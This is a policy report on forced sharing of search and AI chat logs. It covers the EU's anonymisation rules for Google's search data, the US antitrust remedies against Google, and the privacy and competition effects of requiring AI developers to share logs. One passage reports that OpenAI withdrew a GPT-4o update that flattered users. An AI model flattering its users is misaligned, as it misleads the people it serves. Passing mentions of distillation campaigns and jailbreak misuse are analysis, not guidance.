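Google must deliver the records in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches. That delay does little harm to a company that wants to improve how it ranks search results, but with the same delay, a safety warning about the water-pump saboteur would often arrive too late.

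Recipients may use the data only to develop their search services. They may not use it to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results. A chatbot company may use it to improve how its product finds web pages, but not to train the product's language model.

This distinction will be difficult to enforce. PPC Land reports that recipients may train or fine-tune ranking, retrieval and chatbot models, provided they first test that the models don't reproduce people's searches. An auditor would have to distinguish permitted work on a chatbot's search from forbidden training of its language model, when the same engineers might do both. A ban on using shared AI logs for distillation would be difficult to enforce for the same reason, and developers would gain more by breaking it.

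### One search through the four steps

Suppose a nurse in Ghent types "debt help for nursses ghent" on a tablet, and Google corrects the spelling. Google has to put the search through four steps before a rival can see it.

Google deletes the nurse's account name, internet address and device identifier, and reduces the exact time of her search to the day. It also deletes measurements of the results on her screen, because an unusual combination of sizes can point to one device. Finally, it deletes results that draw on her account, such as directions to her home.

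**Suppressing rare terms and long queries.** Software treats each name, address, phone number or set of bank details it finds as one unit, and each remaining word as its own unit. Every unit must have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area over 13 months. "Debt", "help", "for", "nurses" and "ghent" would pass easily. The misspelled "nursses" might not, and Google would then drop the original wording and keep the corrected query. If the nurse had added her sister's full name, Google would delete the whole record unless more than 50 people had searched for that name.

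The query must also be shorter than a limit that Google calculates for each language so that 95% of unique queries fall below it.

The name rule works only when the detection software recognises a name. If the software misses "Priya Nair", it will treat "priya" and "nair" as two ordinary words, and both are common enough to pass.

Google may share a record's region, language and device type only if at least 1,000 signed-in users searched with the same combination that day. Regions normally have 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. If only 600 signed-in users around Ghent searched in English on a tablet that day, Google replaces the region with Belgium. If Belgium also has too few, Google deletes the record. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. Google also replaces exact viewing times with one of five broad ranges.

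This is k-anonymity for the background details only. The word "ghent" stays in the query, so hiding the region achieves little for this nurse.

Google cuts search histories into short sessions. The nurse then searches for "debt help for nurses ghent free". Because the new query contains the old one, Google links the two with a random code. It does the same when a user clicks on a suggested query. A session can contain at most three queries, and sessions can't overlap. When the nurse later looks for a divorce lawyer, that search becomes a separate record. Google shuffles the order of the records before sending them.

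| Detail | Google's record | Record that rivals receive |
|---|---|---|
| Account and device | Account name, internet address, device identifier | None |
| Time | 14 October, 22:41:07 | 14 October |
| Text as typed | debt help for nursses ghent | None, if the misspelling is rare |
| Corrected text | debt help for nurses ghent | The same |
| Region | Ghent | Belgium |
| Language and device type | English, tablet | The same |
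| Time spent on the results | 48 seconds | One of five bands |
| Search with "free" added | Linked to the account | Linked by a random code |
| Search for a divorce lawyer | Linked to the account | Separate record |

### How much of the data survives

The main change is that the Commission counts the people who have used each part of a query, whereas Google counted the people who had typed the whole query. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* gives the example of "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Google's rule might discard it because few people type exactly those words, but each part is common enough to pass the Commission's test.

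| Method | Test | Effect on unique queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google's programme from 2024 | 30 users typed the identical query | Removes 90–100% |
| Google's proposal of May 2026 | Replaces a rare query with the nearest common one | Leaves under 10% in their original wording over 13 months |
| Commission's decision | More than 50 users included each word or name | Removes 10–20% |

Google's May proposal would have kept more records than its first programme, but with altered text. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". The software rated the two queries as 97% similar, although the person searching wanted a bus and the altered query could come from a driver.

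The Commission could apparently have required more privacy with only a modest loss of data. Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 users would have increased the share of unique queries removed by less than 10 percentage points. Knight Georgetown Institute (2026) published slides on an alternative method, which excluded 7.25% of DuckDuckGo's English searches and would exclude about 2% at Google's volume. The loss presumably shrinks because more words reach a threshold when more people search. A small AI developer that applied the same kind of rule would therefore lose a larger share of its logs than OpenAI would.

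The order also releases many rare queries. PPC Land reports that 80% to 90% of queries over 13 months were each entered by only one user. If the word test removes at most 20% of unique queries, then at least 60% of unique queries were each entered by only one person and still pass. This estimate is rough because one figure is global and the other covers Europe. Rivals want the data for its rare queries, which are also why critics consider it unsafe.

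### Whose identity the law protects

Google and the Commission disagree about what "anonymised" means. Google says identification must be practically impossible before the data leaves its computers, whatever a recipient promises. The Commission relies on draft guidance it wrote with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators. Under this draft, Google should choose the anonymisation method that "preserves the most quality and usefulness of the data", and contracts and other controls can deal with the remaining risk.

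The draft guidance also gives stronger protection to the person searching than to the people named in a search. Lison and colleagues explain that it requires other people's personal data to be "at a minimum pseudonymised". The Commission reasons that someone who searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé needs anonymity, but that Mbappé's name can stay. Recipients remain responsible under data protection law for what they do with such names.

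That is reasonable for footballers and less so for private people. The 50-user rule gives private people some protection, since few strangers search for the nurse's sister. A law on AI logs that copied the Commission's interpretation would give relatives, patients and customers less protection than it gives the user who typed in their details.

### Contracts, audits and price

Each recipient has to keep the search data in a separate computer environment, where it can't combine the data with other records. It may not try to identify anyone or work out which searches came from the same person. It must encrypt the data, log every access and delete the data after 13 months. It can't pass any of the data on.

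An independent auditor must approve these arrangements before the recipient gets any data. The auditor checks them again within six months and then every year, and the Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach. The auditor also looks for credible plans to build a better search engine, which should discourage companies that want the data for something else.

Google's best argument against relying on contracts is that nobody could reliably detect a recipient that broke them. A search engine that receives Google's logs already has its own, often from the same people, and an employee who secretly compared the two might leave little trace. The separate environment makes such a comparison harder. Audits can show that the controls work when tested, but they can't prove that nobody has bypassed them.

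The price covers Google's extra cost of preparing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. Google may charge very large recipients more, but not small and medium-sized companies. Google wanted a price based on the data's value, and its models produced totals as high as $20–25 billion. Most of the rivals the Commission consulted preferred a cost-based price, and some pointed to a US court that ordered similar sharing at marginal cost.

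Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the final measures points out that a low price also gives Google a reason to delay the data or make it less useful, since Google will earn almost nothing from licences while helping its competitors. AI developers under a sharing duty would have the same incentive, so regulators would have to check the quality of the data they sent.

### The two-hour attack

On 27 April, eleven days after receiving the draft rules, Google told the news outlet Politico that its security team had defeated the privacy protections in the draft rules in less than two hours. The team had reportedly linked searches to named people, and in some cases to sensitive facts such as a pregnancy.

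The Commission examined this claim and found it unconvincing. By its account, Google used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power, and tested for at least two months. The testers also faced none of the access controls or monitoring that recipients will face. *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* adds that Google hadn't published its method, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

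The two months don't refute the two hours, because Google made its claim near the start of that period. The Commission's stronger objection concerns what the attack showed. It considers the risk too high if an attacker can do any of three things with high certainty:

- choose a particular person and find some of that person's searches;
- pick a search at random and work out who made it;
- identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods.

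Google had chosen its examples from the worst cases and, in the Commission's view, had done none of these. This fairly answers the suggestion that everyone is exposed, but it is less reassuring for the people in the worst cases, because a real attacker would also start with the easiest targets.

Google's own figures suggest that the most obvious cases are rare. In a week of European searches, Google found about 2,400 that contained both a name and an exact address. The 50-user rule, which had not yet been applied, should remove most of them, and some of the addresses may have belonged to doctors' offices rather than homes.

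### The Commission's own tests

Two outside experts tested the method for the Commission. They focused on whether someone could relink one person's scattered searches, because a linked search history exposed the woman in the AOL data.

In one experiment, a language model proposed 30,000 groups of searches that might have come from the same user. The researchers read only five of these groups, although they chose the most sensitive ones. PPC Land reports that many groups were wrong and that none of the correct ones directly identified anybody.

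The other experiment measured how often such links were right. For searches on loosely similar subjects, the success rate was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000 queries. For unrelated subjects, such as the nurse's debts and her divorce, it was close to that of a random guess. Very similar searches were much easier to link correctly. The experts' report gave a success rate of 20% for them in a group of 5,000, but Google noticed that this figure was for groups of 50,000 and that the correct one was about 50%.

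The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't affect the findings. It is right about unrelated searches, which matter most for building a profile of someone's life. It also notes that the final rules require 1,000 users per group rather than 1,000 queries, so real groups will be larger and searches harder to link. But a 50% success rate is high for people who search repeatedly for one unusual subject, such as virologists or patients with a rare disease.

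Google also complained that the tests concentrated on English and on searches made on the same day. The complaint about same-day searches is more serious, because a recipient can keep 13 months of data and look for the same unusual interest week after week.

The Commission's experts had less opportunity to test than Google. They asked for data on 11 February and couldn't use it properly until 8 April, partly because of problems with Google's cloud system. Google replied that it had never intended that system for privacy testing. A law on AI logs should give independent testers access before it sets an anonymisation standard, because otherwise the company that opposes sharing will have most of the evidence.

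Google also influenced the public consultation. It contacted more than 60 outside parties, at least 30 of which then sent comments or approached the Commission. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged all contributions on their merits.

### Which criticisms the final rules answered

Much of the published criticism concerned the April draft, which the Commission tightened before July.

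| Criticism | April draft | July decision | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of users are too small | At least 50 users | At least 1,000 | Largely |
| Long sessions can reveal a person | No maximum length | Three queries | Largely |
| Recipients can match the data with their own logs | No separate environment | Separate environment required | Partly |
| Google has too much freedom in choosing detection software | Few limits | Publicly available software, with regular reports on its performance | Partly |
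| Rare combinations of common words survive | Each part checked alone | Unchanged | No |
| Google deletes rare queries when it could make them less specific | Deletion | Unchanged | No |

Lison and colleagues are mainly concerned about the surviving combinations. Google checks whether each word is common, whether the query is short and whether enough people share the background details. It doesn't check how many people made that exact search with those details, and there may be only one. Lison and colleagues would apply k-anonymity to the whole record, which Google could often achieve by making a query vaguer instead of deleting it. They accept that this would alter more queries than the Commission's approach.

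*Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* replies that a query can be unique simply because people phrase things differently. Perhaps only one person ever typed "best climbing gym Vienna 2026", but that doesn't reveal who it was. This argument is convincing for most searches, which are too short to contain much about the person, but it becomes less so as the text gets longer.

### Google's appeal

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's complaint that it would have to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google also asked for interim measures, which would suspend the order until the court decides the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). By early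 December there was no report of a ruling on that request. An appeal doesn't suspend an order by itself, so Google must still comply or risk fines of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Google had to finish the dataset by November 2026 and has until January 2027 to set the final price. Applicants could first get samples on 16 November, according to *Google publishes the rules for licensing its European search data* (Fernandez, 2026). It is therefore too early to know whether the data helps rivals or exposes anyone. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen them sooner if new tests show that they don't work. Reopening them would protect future searches better than those already sent, although the 13-month limit should eventually remove the old copies.

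Google has a commercial interest in a suspension, but it also has a good argument for one. If the court allows sharing now and later finds the anonymisation inadequate, nobody can undo what recipients have already learned from the data. If Google wins a suspension but loses the case, its rivals will have waited longer for data they have lacked for years. That delay would also harm them, because chatbots and search engines are competing for users now.

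### The same steps applied to a chat message

The Commission hasn't yet decided how to share long conversations. It concluded that Gemini, Google's chatbot, is one of the ways people reach Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini data to later talks because Gemini processes queries differently. What follows is therefore this report's own untested inference from the search rules.

Suppose the invented scientist writes a 300-word message, or about 1,700 characters, describing her bat-virus laboratory and her sister's seizures. Removing the account details works as it does for a search. The length rule then deletes the message, since 95% of searches are surely far shorter. A regulator would have to set a new limit for chats, and any limit that allowed this message would also allow a lot of personal detail.

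The word test would cause a different problem. A message passes only if every word and name in it is common, so longer messages have more chances to fail. The table assumes that each word is equally likely to be rare, independently of the others.

| Share of words that are rare | Four-word searches that pass | 300-word messages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 74% |
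| 1 in 10,000 | 99.96% | 97% |

Chats contain plenty of rare items, including file names, misspellings, fragments of code and the names of colleagues, so the first row may be more accurate than the last. The test could then delete nearly all long messages, including harmless ones that contain a typing error. It would still keep "I run the only bat-virus laboratory in Leeds", which identifies its author, because all its words are ordinary.

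Lison and colleagues suggest making searches less specific. Doing the same to the message would leave only a short summary, which is the usual limitation of k-anonymity with long texts.

A large developer could still group users by region, language and device, but this would do little to protect the scientist, because she states her city and job in the message. A smaller developer might not have 1,000 users a day in most regions, and would then have to replace the region with the country or delete the records.

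The three-query limit would break up most conversations. People often explain their situation in one message and refer back to it for the next 20, so three consecutive messages might make no sense alone. Longer sessions would be more useful but would reveal more about the user. Google's closest equivalent to these conversations is AI Mode, and there the Commission chose to have Google share only the first query.

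Finally, a chat log contains the model's answers. An answer to the scientist might repeat that her sister has seizures, so a developer would have to anonymise answers as well as questions. If the developer left the answers out to prevent distillation, nobody could use the record to judge whether the model had given dangerous help.

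## What shared logs would do to competition

The European order requires Google to share data to help its rivals compete. A law requiring AI developers to share logs for safety would also affect competition, even if lawmakers didn't intend it to. It might help startups catch up, let companies rely on each other's work instead of doing their own, or give them information they could use to keep prices high. The effects would depend largely on what companies share and who receives it.

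### How user data can protect a leader

Because search engines learn from what people click, a lead in users can sustain itself. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. More users also bring in advertising money, which the company can spend on engineers or on becoming the default search engine on phones. A small rival learns more slowly and struggles to compete.

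AI developers can similarly learn from answers that users reject or ask the model to rewrite. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

This feedback loop protects a leader only while extra data keeps improving the product. Suppose half of all users would click a certain result, and a search engine estimates that share from n searches. Its typical error is 0.5/√n, so it needs four times as much data to halve the error. If Google received nine times as many searches as its rival, its error would be one-third as large.

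| Query | Searches at Google | Searches at the rival | Google's error | Rival's error | Rival's error with both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0.17 points | 0.5 points | 0.16 points |
| Rare | 90 | 10 | 5.3 points | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |

Google's data improves the rival's estimate for the popular query by about a third of a percentage point, which would rarely change the order of the results. It improves the estimate for the rare query by almost 11 points.

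### How much extra search data helps

Studies of real search engines mostly fit this pattern. Tobias Klein and colleagues compared search engines in 2022 and found that a small one could match Google's unpersonalised results when it had enough data. Differences in quality came from less popular queries. They confirmed the result by keeping the small engine's algorithm fixed and varying only its data. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi found in Yahoo's logs that results improved as more people searched for the same thing, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about each person's earlier searches.

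Other evidence suggests smaller benefits. In 2017, Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied search engines that had started deleting their logs sooner, and found little evidence that accuracy suffered. But they tested old data, which may be much less useful than current data from more people. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues concluded that giving Google's click data to Microsoft might have only a limited effect on market shares. They also paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. So Google's lead depends partly on people not trying the alternatives, which sharing data wouldn't change.

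In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the American case about Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched for in one week. Google alone received 93% of them, and Bing alone received 4.8%. Witnesses also described an "80-20 problem," in which a new company can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but the remaining 20% require obscure pages. Mehta expected shared data to help small search engines most, until diminishing returns set in. Neither he nor these studies identified a single amount of data beyond which more is useless, and that amount probably differs for every query.

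### What conversations add to AI models

There is less public evidence about chatbots, because developers keep most of their training methods secret. But conversations can clearly help improve a model. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using tens of thousands of prompts, many from customers, and answers that people wrote or ranked. Reviewers preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

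But a developer may not need many conversations. In 2023, a team led by Meta researchers trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and reviewers rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The underlying model had already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so the examples mainly taught it how to answer. User feedback can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said it suspected that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

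The court in the Google case found little evidence of a strong feedback loop in AI. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Yet Judge Mehta described "constant jockeying for a lead in quality". Google had considered using search clicks in the first stage of training Gemini but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. The evidence also didn't show that Google's user data made its AI products better than others.

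These findings date from 2025, and the feedback loop may strengthen as developers learn more from the long tasks agents perform, where success is easier to measure. For now, the case for sharing conversations to help smaller developers is weaker than the case for sharing rare searches.

### The American case against Google

In August 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, on terms that shut out rivals. The agreements covered about half of American searches. Google paid these partners more than $26 billion in 2021.

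The Justice Department and a group of states asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop the payments and share data. In September 2025 he refused to order the sale or end the payments, but he did order Google to share some data. American courts can deprive a company of the "fruits" of breaking antitrust law, and Google's advantage in data came partly from the illegal agreements.

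| Google's data | Decision | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users' clicks and other reactions to results | Share at least twice | It is central to Google's advantage |
| Search logs used to train a ranking model | Share at least twice | They helped Google answer rare queries |
| List of web pages in Google's index, with dates and spam scores | Share once | It gives rivals a start, but they must still collect the pages |
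| Database of facts about people, places and things | Keep | It doesn't come directly from user data |
| User data for training Gemini | Keep | Nobody showed that it gave Google's AI products an advantage |
| Advertising data | Keep | The request was too broad, with little proof that it would help competition |

Google also keeps its algorithms and ranking signals. The judge distinguished between what Google had learned from having so many users and what its engineers had built. That distinction is harder to apply to an AI log, which contains both the user's question and an answer from the product that rivals want to copy.

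### Who may receive Google's data

The recipients are "qualified competitors". They must meet security standards, accept regular privacy and security audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete in search or search advertising. AI companies such as OpenAI can qualify. The governments that brought the case, not Google, decide who qualifies after consulting a technical committee of five experts.

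Google persuaded the judge to require companies that receive its data to recertify every year. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that a company could otherwise qualify, abandon its plan to compete and misuse the data. The governments had suggested audits instead, but an audit might come only after the damage was done. Recipients also need permission to sell or share the data, and may use it only to serve users through search, search ads or certain AI products.

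Google wanted recipients to use the data only for users in the United States. The judge dropped this condition because it might force a search engine that serves the whole world with one system to build a second system. An AI law that limited the use of shared logs to one country would face the same difficulty.

The technical committee advises on how often Google should share data and helps write the licences. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* (June 2025) criticised the proposed committee for reserving no place for a privacy expert. The final judgment added data privacy and security to the kinds of expertise committee members may have. Brookings, which receives donations from Google, had also wanted an explicit ban on identifying people in the data.

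The committee will receive secrets from Google's rivals as well as from Google. A company that wants to qualify may have to describe products it hasn't launched, and Google wanted access to such information so that it could challenge the committee's recommendations. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May gave Google less than it asked for. For certification, Google can see information the committee relied on only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. The judge feared that wider access would discourage companies from speaking openly to the committee. A clearing house for AI developers would have the same problem whenever a company disputed a warning that relied on a competitor's records.

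### Free-riding and trade secrets

Google's economic expert, Kevin Murphy, argued that Google would innovate less if it had to share the benefits with rivals. The governments' expert, Tasneem Chipty, accepted that free-riding was a problem but expected stronger rivals to push Google to improve. Judge Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty, partly because Google still had huge search profits to protect and was competing in AI. He still limited how often Google must share data, to preserve its incentive to innovate.

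The judge took free-riding more seriously when it came to finished results. For five years, Google must also supply search results that rivals can show their own users. The governments wanted Google to charge only the extra cost of supplying them. Brave, a small company that sells results from its own search index, objected that new companies could then put their names on Google's results at a price Brave couldn't match. The judge agreed and required terms no worse than those Google gives its other customers. He also let rivals use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, with a lower limit later. In AI too, sharing a finished product at a low price can hurt other small companies as well as the leader.

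Google still objects to sharing the data. In January 2026 it argued that it couldn't recover exposed trade secrets if it later won its appeal, and that the judge shouldn't have included AI companies such as OpenAI among the recipients (The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). It also said that sharing would endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). The trade-secret argument is weaker for raw clicks than for algorithms, which Google doesn't have to share. The judge himself expects the user data to remain sensitive even with safeguards.

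### Whether the data will be enough

Critics on the other side fear that the judge removed too much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* points out that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years, and that 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new. Two deliveries of old searches won't help rivals much with new queries.

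The institute also found a possible mistake in the judge's reasoning about the index. He expected rivals to learn which pages Google visits often, but they get a single list, which shows only when Google last visited each page. If Google visited a news site and a forgotten blog yesterday, both have the same date. A second list a week later would reveal the difference.

"At least twice" is a minimum, so the technical committee could recommend more frequent delivery. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls for nearly real-time delivery. One contributor works for DuckDuckGo, which would benefit from this, but the argument that search data ages quickly is sound.

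Cooper and Arnao (2026) offer a more hopeful precedent in *Designing Europe's Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era*. In 1956 AT&T agreed to license its patents for free, and later research linked this to a 12% increase in innovation. But Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that innovation rose only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, AT&T could still keep competitors out. Similarly, Google's rivals could get better data and still struggle to reach users, because Google may still pay to be the default search engine.

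### Where the case stands

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing of data and search results in the meantime. The consumer group Public Knowledge (2026) opposed the request. The judge refused the request on 7 May but left Google free to ask again. Sharing was still months away, so nobody could identify a concrete harm. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

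Both sides have appealed. The governments want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that lets Google keep paying for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October Google replied that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. If the court overturns the monopoly finding, the duty to share will lose its legal basis.

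### Why one monopolist's duty doesn't fit a whole industry

The judge tied each part of the order to something Google had done wrong. He refused requests when the link was weak or the evidence was thin, and the order lasts only six years. No court has found that OpenAI, Anthropic or a startup gained its users' conversations through illegal agreements, so there are no illegal gains to take away.

A legislature can impose a duty on companies that haven't broken the law, as Europe's rules for dominant companies show. But it still needs a justification, and safety doesn't justify sharing everything that might help competition.

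Google must give data to smaller rivals and gets none of theirs, but a duty on all AI developers would also send startups' logs to OpenAI and Google. Suppose a startup has spent two years learning how lawyers use its model to check contracts. Its logs show which tasks lawyers will pay for and where the model fails. A large competitor has more engineers to use that knowledge, so a duty that seems to treat everyone equally could strengthen the leaders.

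### What AI logs would give rivals

The model's answers are the most obviously valuable part of the logs, because a rival can use them for distillation. If OpenAI shared 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 2.5 billion daily exchanges, it would take just over six days for its rivals to receive more than the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign against Claude.

Ordinary conversations are less useful for distillation than exchanges designed for it. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style but closed little of the gap in ability. But in 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained a model called s1 on only 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Removing the model's reasoning from shared logs would therefore protect developers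 more than halving the number of conversations.

Logs also contain customers' business secrets. In 2023 Samsung restricted its employees' use of chatbots after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. The developer receiving the logs, or a company under the same owner, might compete with the customer. Google's parent company, for instance, owns Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. If another drug company used Claude to analyse an unpublished molecule, sending the log to Google would give the secret to a competitor's sister company. Even if the conversations were removed, account names and usage volumes would show rival developers which customers to target.

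Sharing could also weaken developers' own safety work. If one developer can rely on another's warnings, it may hire fewer investigators. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model of computer security that companies that share information may spend less on their own protection and try to free-ride on others. The saving is welcome if it comes from ending duplicate work, but not if every company is waiting for another to find a saboteur.

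### Small companies and missing logs

Many compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. Every developer would need someone to review cases, answer competitors and keep the data secure. If that work costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion but 10% at one that earns $20 million.

Requiring developers to share logs could concentrate the AI market. Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, is a partial precedent, though it covers far more than sharing. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that soon after it took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Exempting small AI developers from sharing would prevent some of this concentration, but a user banned by a large developer could then move to an exempt one.

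A duty to share would also give developers a reason to store less, because any log they kept could reach a rival, leak or upset a customer. A developer would probably keep the logs it needs for its product and delete those with little commercial value. If old logs add as little to quality as Chiou and Tucker's study of search engines suggests, the developer would lose almost nothing by deleting them, even if investigators later needed them.

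Business customers would also push developers to keep fewer logs by asking for zero-retention contracts. A developer's own safety team would then have fewer logs to review, so a badly designed sharing requirement could make misuse harder to detect even within a single company. Regulators would find the reduced retention hard to challenge. Arnao and colleagues warn that large technology firms often answer requests by saying they "do not keep this data".

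According to Brookings, an early American proposal in the Google case would have barred Google from using or keeping any data that it couldn't share with rivals for privacy or security reasons. Applied to AI, such a rule would make developers lose their most sensitive records, including some that they need to recognise a returning offender.

### When competitors may exchange information

American antitrust law allows competitors to exchange information unless doing so unreasonably restrains trade. An agreement to fix prices is illegal in itself, but courts usually judge an exchange of information by its purpose, its likely effects and the structure of the market. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers who had told each other the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They hadn't agreed on what to charge, but the exchange kept prices steady.

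The risk to competition is greatest when companies share recent, detailed information about prices, costs, customers or plans, especially in an industry with few companies. Full AI logs, unlike phishing addresses, would reveal some of this information. If developer A learned that a bank had doubled its use of developer B's model, A might compete harder for the bank, or the two developers might quietly avoid pursuing each other's customers.

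If A, B and C agreed to ban the same customer, a court might also treat it as an illegal boycott. That is less likely if each company receives a warning about the customer and decides for itself what to do.

Official guidance supports narrow sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details such as malware signatures differ from prices and business plans. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a sharing plan in advance. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts some exchanges from antitrust law, but it wasn't written for jailbreaks, distillation or plans to make a biological weapon.

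In 2023 the agencies also withdrew guidance that had for years given some exchanges of data in health care a "safety zone". An exchange qualified if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI developers could hardly have used the safety zone anyway, because a three-month-old warning is nearly useless, and one company had most of the chatbot market and would probably have supplied more than a quarter of the data.

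This helps explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum were so cautious about discussing distillation. Their uncertainty seems genuine, but it is more about countermeasures than warnings. A developer can easily defend telling another developer about a reseller's network address. Agreeing to cut off the reseller, raise prices for certain customers or hide models' reasoning from everyone is riskier, because these decisions affect the product.

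A legal duty to share logs would remove some of this uncertainty, since a company that sends exactly what a statute requires has a good defence. It wouldn't automatically protect related conversations, in which engineers discussing a suspicious account might also discuss next month's prices. The law should therefore specify which exchanges it protects and keep price-fixing and agreements to divide customers illegal.

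### What use limits and a clearing house could change

Limits on how recipients use shared logs are hard to enforce when violations can go undetected, as with Google's search data. A ban on reselling the logs works better than a ban on training a model on the answers in them, because resold copies may turn up elsewhere. A clearing house can prevent such training by withholding the answers.

| Effect | Limits on use | Clearing house |
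|---|---|---|
| Distillation from shared answers | Help little, because breaches are hard to detect | Prevents most of it by removing answers and reasoning |
| Exposure of business secrets | Help somewhat | Reduces it by passing on only identifiers and a reason |
| Coordination on prices or customers | Help somewhat | Reduces it by withholding prices, volumes and customer lists |
| Free-riding on others' safety work | Don't help | Can record who contributes, but can't make the work good |
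| Costs for small companies | Add to them | Can lower them with shared software and staff |
| Developers keeping fewer logs | Help a little | Reduces fear of rivals, but not the wish to save money or please customers |

Sharing information through a clearing house doesn't by itself make the exchange legal. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors and sends them detailed reports. The department alleged that the reports helped the processors raise prices. An AI clearing house should therefore have staff who don't work for any developer, and it shouldn't collect commercial information it doesn't need.

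These protections would also remove most of the help shared logs could give startups in building better models. A startup would still benefit from warnings about problems it couldn't afford to discover alone. If a legislature also wants to help startups catch up, it could fund public collections of conversations from users who agree to take part, without making any developer hand over its customers' logs.

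## Writing a duty and checking that it works

A clearing house that passes on only identifiers and a reason would protect most trade secrets, but it would still move personal information between companies, which privacy law, communications law and the US Constitution all restrict. A drafter should start with these limits, because they rule out some designs and make others much easier.

### What the law already restricts

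Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. A developer sharing logs for safety could rely on either a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. The GDPR mentions fraud prevention as a possible legitimate interest. But in 2023 the EU's highest court said that Meta generally couldn't rely on legitimate interest to process data for the police, because fighting crime isn't part of its business. A developer that warned a rival to protect a town's water supply might face the same objection.

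A legal duty would therefore give sharing a stronger legal basis in Europe than a voluntary exchange would have, but only if the duty came from EU or member-state law. An American statute doesn't count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR. If Congress required Anthropic to warn OpenAI about a customer in Lyon, Anthropic would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

The GDPR also forbids companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The statute should name a single purpose, such as finding people who are trying to cause listed harms, and forbid recipients from using warnings for training models, marketing or hiring. Records about criminal offences need specific legal authority and safeguards, and a note that someone planned sabotage may well count as such a record.

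In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which, with some exceptions, stops companies that carry or store messages for the public from revealing the contents. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) argues that the Act protects both prompts and answers as contents. Courts have treated exchanges between people and websites as communications for over 20 years, even though a computer replies. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) also says the Act probably covers chatbots, but found no reported decision that settles the question.

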